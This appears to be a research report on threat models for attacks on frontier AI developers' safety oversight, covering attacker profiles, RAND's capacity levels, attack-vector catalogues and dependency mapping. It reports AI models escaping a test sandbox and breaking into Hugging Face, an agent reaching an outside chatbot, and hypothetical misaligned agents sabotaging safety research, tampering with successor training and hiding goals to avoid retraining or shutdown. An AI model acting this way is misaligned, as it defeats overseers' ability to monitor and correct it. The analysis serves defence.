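# Threat models for attacks on the oversight and security processes of frontier AI developers

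## What is being attacked, and what a threat model contains

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. A model acquires its behaviour in training rather than from engineers writing it line by line, so developers learn how it behaves mostly by testing it and watching it work. They use these findings to decide whether to keep training the model, let their own staff use it, or release it. The procedures that produce the findings (evaluation, monitoring, review and incident reporting) make up the developer's oversight process. A threat model for that process is a structured account of which parts need protection, who might attack them, how, with what effect, and what obstacles the attackers would face.

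"Threat model" has another common meaning in this field. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the term for a path by which a model could bring about a catastrophe, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. This report is concerned instead with what people might do to the process that judges a model.

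### From training to release

OpenAI's recent practice is a convenient example because the company has described it in some detail and one of its models, Astra, triggered several of the checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, sealed computing environments without live internet access, because it cannot yet rely on the model's good conduct to prevent harm. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors monitor the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of output and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system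 pages staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed for the activity it covers.

According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an AI agent in training used a misconfigured network service on 20 September 2026 to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught it within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes after that, but the work stopped only two and a half hours later. OpenAI also has a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though it does not speed up the decision to give that order.

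Capability evaluations test the limits of what the model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit unknown security flaws. The developer compares the results with thresholds in its safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of capability to required protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold cannot be deployed until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and one that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that it was. This was the company's first such designation.

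OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and put its largest planned run on hold. It cited the early evidence on Astra and an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Safety evaluations measure what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. Before staff may use a model outside the sandbox, OpenAI tests whether it respects security restrictions and how reliably a monitor could spot misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. According to 日本時事新聞, the model then gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Outsiders see little of this period of internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that it commonly lasts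 weeks or months, and that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

Third-party evaluators test the most capable models before release. How much their findings prove depends on what they are allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out material deception by the audited company only at the fourth. The paper places the best current practice at level one and describes levels three and four as not yet feasible. Outside tests therefore still rely on information that the developer supplies.

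All of these stages depend on security controls. Anthropic (2026) lists controls it planned in October 2024, including central storage of security logs and a requirement that more than one person approve access to the model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts then draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, which they share with the board and the company's oversight trust. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and a board committee oversees the process. At both companies, the decision-makers read reports about the tests rather than rerunning them.

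The rules that connect findings to decisions are looser than the word "threshold" suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Many frameworks said only that the company "may consider" a step such as pausing, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores rate the written frameworks rather than the companies' conduct, and some of the frameworks have since changed. Still, a false figure is more likely to go unnoticed when few people have the job of checking it.

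After release, monitoring continues and incident reporting begins. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU's Code of Practice allows 2 to 15 days depending on severity, according to Delaney and colleagues.

These processes now have legal significance, so a false test result can mislead a regulator as well as a chief executive. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for violating it. New York's RAISE Act, which has substantially the same text, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers can show compliance with the EU AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which obliges them to supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies have agreed to form internal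 safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in December.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security traditionally aims to protect three properties, which *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies to AI. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and an attacker breaches it by stealing model weights. Integrity means that nobody has altered data, models or records without authority. An attacker breaches it by planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. Availability means that systems work when people need them, and an attacker breaches it by flooding a data centre with traffic until it stops responding.

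Banerjee and Aarne consider availability well protected because outages lose customers. This is true of products but less clearly true of monitors, which have no customers and might fail unnoticed while the models they watch keep running. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has addressed this problem in one place by designing its frontier research models to stop producing output if its central stop control fails.

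In testing, the three properties depend on one another. Evaluators keep their questions private because a model trained on them can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. A breach of confidentiality can therefore produce a misleading score. Developers, meanwhile, do not want to hand their weights to an evaluator. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a way to run the test under cryptographic guarantees so that neither side has to reveal its secret to the other. The method's developers have used it on one frontier-class proprietary model. Testing the largest models this way will require many linked machines with the same protection, a system that has yet to be built.

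### Theft and corrupted judgement

Attackers may steal an asset or corrupt the evidence used to make a decision, and a developer that is well defended against theft can still have little or no protection against corrupted evidence.

A thief who copies a model's weights can strip out its safety training and run the copy without the developer's safeguards, but what the developer believes about its own model is still true. If someone instead falsifies a safety test, there is no unusual data transfer for a security team to notice. The people in charge then release a dangerous model through their own channels and assure others in good faith that it is safe.

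The alteration can be small. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a taxonomy of ways in which AI models might undermine their overseers, describes how a model helping with safety research might introduce slight systematic biases into data analysis or selectively emphasise favourable results. A person could do the same, and subtle statistical manipulation is dangerous partly because it is hard to catch.

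Corrupted evidence is in one respect less harmful than stolen weights, because a developer that discovers a false result can repeat the test and withdraw the model from its own servers, while nobody can recall a stolen copy. But the developer must first suspect a problem, and until then later work may build on the error. Delaney and colleagues argue that sabotage of research inside a developer can compound in this way as one generation of models helps to train the next.

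A rival might also gain from making a model look more dangerous than it is, since OpenAI's August pause shows how much signs of danger can set a developer back. This is an inference from how thresholds work, and there is no recorded case of it.

More decisions may soon depend on written evidence of this kind. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. If regulators or companies adopt the idea, attackers will have more reason to target the documents.

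### The parts of a threat model

A usable threat model specifies the asset, the attacker, the attacker's access, the route taken, the effect, and the countermeasures. In a simple hypothetical case, a model scores above a danger threshold in testing, but the release reviewers see a score below it.

| Part | What it asks | The falsified test result |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What needs protection? | The true result, and the reviewers' accurate picture of the model |
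| Attacker | Who would want to harm it, and why? | An employee with a personal stake in the release date |
| Access | What can the attacker already reach? | Legitimate permission to prepare results for the review |
| Route | How does the harm reach the asset? | The summary no longer matches the original test record |
| Effect | What happens as a result? | The company releases the model without the protections its real abilities call for |
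| Countermeasure | What would prevent or reveal it? | Protected original records, and a repeat of the test by someone else |

Stelling and colleagues describe the core of safety frameworks as an if-then rule: if a measure of risk reaches a set level, a matching level of protection must be in place. Falsifying one score therefore has a larger effect than just corrupting a measurement, because a false low score stops anyone from switching on the protections, even if the attacker never touches them.

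The simplest countermeasure is a record that nobody can edit unnoticed. OpenAI has recommended keeping transcripts of AI agents' actions in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In the example, this would preserve the original result, but somebody would still have to compare it with the summary. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside protected hardware that produces a cryptographic proof of which model took which test and what the result was, then publishing that proof in a public register. An altered summary would not match the published proof. The proof would not show that the test was a good one, or that the model had performed as well as it could.

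Anthropic's policy also provides for sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches anonymously, so any employees who know the real figure could notice an altered one and report it.

Changing one row of the table changes others. If the attacker is an AI agent instead of an employee, the motive is no longer meeting a release date, background checks are useless, and the access may be much wider. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, tests whether models sabotage safety research when acting as research assistants inside an AI developer. Anthropic also warns that AI systems used heavily within AI companies could manipulate the evidence people use to judge the systems' safety.

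### What the published threat models cover

No published threat model covers the whole chain. The best-known, *Securing AI Model Weights* from the research institute RAND, covers theft of the weights and grades attackers and defences on matching five-step scales. Other work covers leaks of algorithmic insights, meaning the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems. The British security think tank RUSI has examined the access that outside evaluators receive.

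Banerjee and Aarne cover tampering with the model itself, either to degrade it or to make it serve the attacker's ends. They treat poisoned training data as the main route and exclude attacks on training infrastructure that only slow development. Delaney and colleagues come closest to covering attacks on the oversight process, since the harms they list include corrupted evaluations and sabotaged safety research. They consider attacks by insiders and misbehaving AI systems, and exclude external hackers who aren't working with an insider.

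Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has received too little attention compared with theft, and that it has no equivalent of RAND's framework. They are making the case for their own subject, but METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve policies is consistent with their view. Eleven of the policies included security for model weights, while protecting the integrity of test results was not among the nine common elements METR identified. Integrity has received somewhat more attention since then. Anthropic now plans to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for problems, including suspicious conduct by insiders.

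The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says some researchers worry that tampering could give one person or a small group covert influence over highly capable models, while others think security measures will be enough to prevent it. Both groups are discussing altered models. Altered evidence about an unaltered model, as in the table above, has received even less study, and defending against it starts with knowing who would have the motive and the access.

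## Who could attack: motives, resources and access

Security planners usually describe attackers by the resources they can use. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attacks into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5. Lead author Sella Nevo and his colleagues developed the levels with experts after interviewing 32 people from AI companies, the security industry and government.

### The five operational capacities

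| Level and title | People and expertise | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
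| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals, or an insider with far less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million (an insider has much less) | Major infrastructure but no access; for an insider, the reverse |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications |
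| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

RAND defines the levels by resources and uses the titles only as examples, because the same group can appear at several levels. A capable criminal gang is running an OC2 operation when it attacks thousands of websites at once, hoping that a few are vulnerable, and an OC3 operation when it spends months and a million dollars on one company.

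States vary in the same way. Most countries can mount operations no more advanced than OC4, while the most capable ones run more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo compares OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special operations units. Whether a developer is secure against China, for example, therefore depends on how badly China wants what the developer has.

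RAND puts both insiders and crime syndicates at OC3. A syndicate has money and skill but no inside access. A senior researcher already has that access, but may not know how to hack. RAND groups them because robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. Nevo adds that both can get past the first line of defence. The insider is already behind it, and the syndicate may hold a zero-day, a software flaw that the defender doesn't yet know about.

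That is a sensible way to plan a security budget, but it is less useful for judging who could corrupt an oversight process, because an employee needs no money or tools to change a figure in a release review.

RAND also estimated the chance that one operation at each level would succeed with particular methods against an average technology company with basic security. Tricking staff into giving up access has a 40–60% chance of working even for amateurs. Bribery and extortion have at most a 20% chance at OC1 and OC2 but a 60–80% chance at OC3. Getting the attacker's own candidate hired is unlikely to work below OC4. These figures are rough averages of expert opinion about stealing weights, and nobody has produced equivalents for falsifying a safety test.

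Confidence in the scale is lower at its higher levels. Nevo says defenders see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks a year and understand them well. At the top level, some experts told RAND that standard industry practice would stop any state, while others said no physically possible defense would. Nevo thinks the evidence rules out the first view and that the second is somewhat overstated. Public records do little to settle the question, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

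*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the five definitions unchanged and applies them to leaked research methods. Its experts judged several routes feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

### Four profiles of people and systems that might tamper

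Banerjee and Aarne start from motive. They describe four kinds of actor that might tamper with a model and judge, in words rather than probabilities, how likely each is to try.

Nation-states are considered the most likely attackers. A government might want to weaken American AI, steal intellectual property, or sabotage a military system with a fault that stays hidden during testing. It can get in by hacking, recruiting or deceiving staff, or compromising a supplier. The main restraint is the risk of exposure, which could damage diplomatic relations or lead to sanctions or retaliation. Even a rich state has a limited stock of zero-days and may not want to use one on a minor target.

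Banerjee and Aarne think insiders are moderately likely to attack. An insider may act from ideology or a personal grievance, or because a foreign intelligence service has recruited them, in which case the insider and the state are part of one operation. Insiders already have access to training systems and data, and they know where monitoring is weak.

The deterrent is mostly legal. US espionage law clearly covers an employee who works for a foreign government, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether the main computer-crime statute covers an employee who corrupts a model through legitimate access. The same question might arise if someone falsified a test result with their own login. The category also includes executives, who can often override the controls that would catch anyone else.

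A misaligned AI agent is one whose training gave it goals its developer did not intend. Such an agent might tamper with the training of its successor to preserve those goals. It would already have inside access, since developers use their own models to write code and do research. Banerjee and Aarne think current models probably lack the ability to tamper in this way but may gain it soon. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that models now have some of this ability, whatever the motive was.

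The listed consequences of getting caught are retraining and decommissioning. These are odd deterrents, because an agent trying to preserve its goals could respond to the threat by hiding those goals better.

Terrorist organisations are moderately likely to try and less likely to succeed. Small budgets and limited skills push them towards crude methods, such as planting bad data in public sources that developers might use for training. They risk military retaliation or prosecution. RAND rates the best-resourced groups as more capable, placing them at OC3. Terrorists are probably the least relevant of the four to the oversight process, because posting text online does not give them access to test records, which sit on a company's private systems.

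These judgements concern altered models. For altered evidence, insiders might well rank ahead of states, because preparing and handling evidence is part of their jobs.

### Criminals who want money

Banerjee and Aarne leave out financially motivated criminals. They argue that tampering with a model takes a lot of skill and pays badly compared with stealing weights, stealing data or holding a company's systems to ransom. In a footnote, they consider one exception. If financial firms relied on a model for trading signals, an attacker could bias it towards certain shares, buy them in advance and profit when the price rose. Banerjee and Aarne think this would be too unpredictable and too much work to compete with simpler crimes.

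This argument is reasonable for tampering, but it depends on theft and extortion being more profitable, so criminals also have a reason to target the oversight process for theft and extortion. Draft risk reports and unpublished incident reports could embarrass a developer if they leaked, which makes them useful for extortion. A thief who read a bad safety finding before investors did could also trade on it. That scheme requires no tampering and avoids most of the obstacles in the footnote. There is no recorded case of either, but criminals have come close.

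The nearest case is in Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A Russian-speaking criminal actor, which Anthropic calls GTG-50020, had been breaking into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

The same actor then turned to the AI industry. It extracted credentials from an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, including the vendor's keys for using several companies' AI models, and went on to attack about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed, and it never got into Anthropic's own systems. The actor wasn't after test results, but the first system it broke into was used to evaluate AI, and an intruder with other interests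 might have looked at the results.

Extortion is also a well-developed business. Anthropic describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. These suspected affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and posted stolen material on a public website to pressure the victim to pay.

One of the attackers also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies it had infiltrated and extorted. Bug bounties are meant to improve security by rewarding outsiders who report flaws, but this attacker was already exploiting them, and it also appeared to search other people's reports for leads.

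### Competitors and people with a cause

The best evidence about competitors concerns distillation, the training of a model on a better model's answers. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's accusation that seven laboratories based in China have done this to Claude since February. Operators affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest campaign, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

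Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, so a similar accusation from a second source is useful. In the same week, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese AI companies of a systematic effort to distil American models.

Distillation shows that some companies will use false identities to catch up with a rival. It does not involve breaking into the rival's systems, however, and Anthropic does not accuse any competitor of stealing or altering safety evidence. Neither do the US agencies, in CyberScoop's account. A competitor might still want a rival's test results, which reveal what an unreleased model can do, and might want to delay the rival by causing a false alarm. So far, these possible motives are the only reason to suspect competitors of attacks of this kind.

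One detailed example of a politically motivated individual is a French-speaking activist who, acting alone in spring 2026, used Claude against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. None of the targets were AI developers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist broke into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from a platform for managing political campaigns. They also built a searchable database from stolen material so that others could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. The attacks ran for a month, entirely on AI access stolen from other customers.

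Someone with similar skills and a grudge against AI companies could try to leak a developer's unpublished safety findings. An activist might see leaking them as a public service, and so be less deterred by the threat of prosecution.

### Has AI levelled attackers?

Anthropic cites the French activist as evidence that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed operations and individuals. In its view, the main difference is now intent rather than sophistication. If so, a ranking based on headcount and budget seems out of date.

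RAND's definitions can accommodate some of this change because they cover operations "comparable to" the work of one, ten or a hundred people. One person whose AI agents do the work of ten professionals is therefore running an OC3 operation. The claim is then about how many people can now reach each level.

In 2024, RAND's experts gave an OC1 operation at most a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day, rising to 20–40% at OC2 and 60–80% at OC3. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, with at least two undergraduate members, that ran automated searches for software flaws around the clock. One search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, which is roughly the kind of output RAND expected from a well-funded team. The students were not beginners, however. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

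Attacks have also become faster. In one of the extortion cases, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Anthropic qualifies its claim by noting that none of the operations depended on a technique new to defenders. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, and in several of the most serious compromises a person directed every step. Anthropic also says it selected the most notable cases it had found, not typical ones.

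A gap between states and individuals remains even among these cases. The report's main state-backed example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic links to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard. The attackers compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, including Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. The French activist mostly broke into websites and databases. AI also made the Russian operation faster, partly by automating repairs to tools that security products had detected. If states and individuals both improve, individuals may become much more dangerous without catching up to states.

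AI gives attackers labour, code and technical knowledge, but not the legal cover, national wiretapping system or decades of intelligence work that partly define OC4 and OC5. So the evidence that AI levels attackers' capabilities is fairly good up to about OC3 and weak above it. Even at the lower levels, a more capable attacker can still fail against a well-defended target, as GTG-50020 did in its attempts to reach the unreleased Claude model.

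This could change quickly. Apart from one distillation case, the misuse Anthropic reported involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Mythos and Fable models.

### The 832 banned accounts

A larger sample gives a less dramatic picture. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. It yielded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

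They then scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Because they added the components instead of multiplying them, someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still receives a substantial score. The score indicates how much attention a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

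The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most users still used AI to prepare attacks rather than carry them out. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, while only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. The autonomous intrusions in the September report therefore look like extreme cases among users who mostly used AI for more ordinary work.

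The finding most relevant to levelling is that skill was a poor guide to risk. Guru and colleagues removed technical sophistication from the score and found that its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest. The number of techniques a user tried was an equally weak guide. The highest-scoring actor was behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. The actor used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users, but stood out because it had built a system in which Claude carried out successive stages of an attack with little human direction.

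This supports the idea that unskilled people can now do more harm, but the sample may exaggerate the effect. It leaves out unskilled users who did nothing alarming enough to get banned, and it may leave out skilled users who were never caught. Both omissions would make skill look less important than it is. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

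Anthropic can observe only its own users, so its data omits attackers who run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A careful intelligence service has the means and a good reason to use such models. The data also omits people who attack without AI, such as an employee who quietly edits a summary. The study is useful evidence about how outsiders' abilities are changing, but it contains very little about insiders, who may be the greater danger to an oversight process.

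### The actors compared

The table combines the published profiles with the cases above. Its claims about what each actor would want from the oversight process are mostly inferences. The exception is criminals' interest in using evaluation systems to reach unreleased models, which GTG-50020 demonstrated.

| Actor | Motive | Access | What they would want from the oversight process | What deters them |
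|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-states | Strategic advantage, intelligence, sabotage | Hacking, recruited staff, suppliers, deception | Knowledge of what unreleased models can do; a false result that lets a compromised model through | Exposure, sanctions, retaliation, the cost of using up scarce tools |
| Insiders | Ideology, grievance, recruitment, personal gain | Legitimate access to systems, data and records | A changed finding, or a leaked one | Prosecution and civil suits, though the law is untested where access was legitimate |
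| Misaligned AI agents | Preserving or advancing unintended goals | Internal use as coding and research assistants | A clean safety result; influence over the next model's training | Retraining or shutdown, which may also encourage concealment |
| Terrorist organisations | Political aims, military advantage, survival | Mainly public data | Little, beyond tests that fail to notice poisoned data | Military retaliation, prosecution, lack of skill |
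| Financially motivated criminals | Ransom, resale, possibly share trading | Stolen credentials, suppliers, evaluation vendors | Unreleased models; confidential findings to sell or use for extortion | Prosecution, easier targets elsewhere |
| Competitors | Catching up with or delaying a rival | Customer accounts, possibly recruited staff | Test results and methods; a false alarm that holds up a release | Lawsuits, loss of access, government action |
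| Politically motivated individuals | Exposing, embarrassing or stopping a developer | Stolen credentials, exposed systems | Unpublished safety findings and incident reports | Prosecution, which matters less to someone acting from conviction |

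## How weak points are mapped

Several of the attackers described above would gain from a false safety result, but they would also need a way to produce one. To find where an attempt could succeed, analysts map the process by recording what each safety decision depends on and which of those things an attacker could reach.

A map of weak points shows how the things to protect are connected, as well as what they are. In Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* (2015), John Lambert complains that defenders keep lists of assets sorted by priority and business function, when those assets really form a graph. Rapid7's *The Dangers Of Linear Thinking* (2016) explains that the points of the graph are things such as computers, applications and user accounts, and the lines between them are security relationships. An attacker gets in wherever they can and then follows the lines,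 so an otherwise unimportant computer can matter a great deal if an administrator logs in from it.

Attackers and defenders map the same connections, so their maps look alike. An attacker needs only one workable path, so a defender has to consider all of them, but the defender can read the company's records and question its staff, while an outsider has to guess. A defender's map also needs to show what would block each path. For example, MITRE (2026), the organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, examines OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and lists each attack technique with its maturity and the measures that would reduce the risk.

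### Tracing a decision back to its dependencies

The mapping procedure has four steps and starts by identifying the decisions that a process informs. For an oversight process, these include whether to continue training, allow internal use, release the model or report an incident. The procedure doesn't start with an asset inventory because the inventory might list thousands of irrelevant laptops and omit a spreadsheet that affects every decision.

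For each decision, the analyst then traces the information behind it back to its source. For example, release reviewers may read a summary that somebody wrote from a test log, and testing software produced that log by running a particular copy of the model. At every stage, certain people and accounts can change what gets passed on. Some stages are often outside the company, such as the work of a contractor or a software library that volunteers maintain.

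Third, the analyst looks for dependencies that checks share. Two checks in different departments can still rely on the same login system, cloud account or overworked engineer. Finally, the analyst ranks the weak points by how feasible an attack would be and how much harm it would do. Feasibility depends on the attacker, while harm depends on the decision at stake and whether anyone would notice the problem in time to reverse it.

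This procedure can miss a job that nobody is doing, because that job leaves no trail to follow. IAPS's *Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks* describes three ways to search for gaps: by the functions an organisation should perform, by the stages of a model's life, and by the methods attackers use. It recommends starting with functions, mainly because the US standards agency NIST already has a framework for them, and developing the other two approaches for later use. For oversight, a check by function would show, for instance, that a developer tests its models carefully but has assigned nobody to compare summaries of the test results with the original results.

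### Why shared dependencies dominate

To see why the third step matters so much, suppose a release decision rests on three checks, each with a 10% chance of being compromised, and a dangerous model gets through only if all three are compromised. If the checks are independent, the chance of all three being compromised is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that all three use one login system, which has a 5% chance of compromise and would expose every check behind it. Either the login system fails, or it holds and the checks all fail separately:

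0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

The risk is now about fifty times higher, although no individual check has got worse. The same arithmetic shows which improvements would help.

| Illustrative arrangement | Chance that every check fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 0.1% |
| Three checks behind one login system | 5.1% |
| The same, with each check's own risk halved | 5.0% |
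| The same, with a fourth check added behind the login system | 5.0% |
| The same, with the login system's risk halved | 2.6% |
| The same, with a fourth check added that does not use the login system | 0.5% |

Halving the risk to all three checks barely reduces the total risk, but adding one check of ordinary quality cuts it by 90% if that check is truly separate. A developer that counts its checks without tracing what they depend on could easily spend its money on the wrong improvement.

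The result depends on the attacker having to defeat every check. Someone who only wants to delay a rival's release might need to corrupt just one, if a single alarming result would stop it. The chance that at least one of the three checks fails is 27.1% without the shared login system and 30.7% with it, so the quality of the individual checks matters much more against this attacker than the login system they share.

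The 0.1% figure is also optimistic because it assumes that the three checks fail independently. That assumption is reasonable for equipment that breaks at random, but one attacker may target all three checks, and a team skilled enough to compromise the first has a better than average chance of compromising the others.

The usual remedy is to divide systems so that no single failure exposes them all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply this idea to research secrets through compartmentalisation. The strictest version gives each group its own facilities, staff and suppliers, so an attacker needs more resources for every additional compartment.

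### RAND's catalogues of attack vectors

To rank weak points, analysts need to know which kinds of attack to consider. RAND (2024) lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct kinds of route, for stealing model weights. The July 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues lists 44 for stealing algorithmic insights. Both studies group their vectors into the same nine categories.

| Category | Example | Vectors for weights (2024) | Vectors for insights (2026) |
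|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting software that nobody has updated | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising existing credentials | Using a password that an employee left exposed | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | Breaking the login or encryption system itself | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing access controls | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific vectors | Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software | 5 | 5 |
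| Non-trivial access to data or networks | Eavesdropping | 3 | 9 |
| Unauthorised physical access | Breaking into a building | 7 | 9 |
| Supply-chain attacks | Compromising a supplier with access to information | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee | 5 | 7 |
| Total | | 38 | 44 |

RAND included an attack vector in the 2024 list if it found evidence that the vector had been used successfully in a real attack. It also included vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret. The 2026 study applied a five-part test, which required, among other things, that a vector need its own security measures and that professionals be able to tell it apart from the others. The catalogue's divisions therefore partly reflect how defenders would respond to each attack.

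Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their list as 38 inherited vectors and six new ones, but it differs from the earlier list by more than six additions. Password guessing and distillation no longer have their own entries, while seduction and front companies now do. The first four categories, which are mostly conventional hacking, shrink from 15 vectors to 10, and the last four grow from 18 to 29. Since the totals depend on how finely the analysts divided each category, a target with 44 vectors isn't necessarily easier to attack than one with 38.

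Neither catalogue is complete, and a real attack usually combines several vectors. Both also focus on theft. A map of an oversight process would need to add ways to alter a finding, withhold it or delay it until after the decision. Some entries would carry over well, since an attacker with a stolen login may be able to change records as well as read them. Others, such as distillation, would help little in falsifying a test.

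### How experts estimated feasibility

RAND asked its experts to estimate the chances that attackers from OC1 to OC5 would succeed. It counted an attack as a success if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. Each estimate combined the chance that the weakness existed, the attacker's ability to exploit it, and the attacker's willingness to accept the cost and risk.

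The answers were scored from 1 to 5, where 1 means at most a 20% chance. Experts gave initial estimates, commented on tentative scores and then debated them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. RAND calls the results a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. It also rejected any claim that an attack was infeasible for a group already known to have carried it out.

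This made sensible use of busy people's time, but an expert who skipped a score may have agreed with it or known nothing about the subject.

When a level includes different types of attacker, each score is for the type that is best at that attack. Together, the OC3 scores may therefore describe a combination of money, skill and access that no single syndicate or insider has.

The experts mostly agreed about conventional hacking and less capable attackers, but disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence operations and the most capable states. They agreed that nobody could be confident about AI-specific attacks. The estimates are therefore least settled for recruited staff and compromised suppliers, which are among the most likely ways into an oversight process.

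RAND used the scores to decide which defences belong at each security level. A level generally needs protection against a vector if the matching attackers score above 1. Eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so only developers worried about attacks by states need to defend against them.

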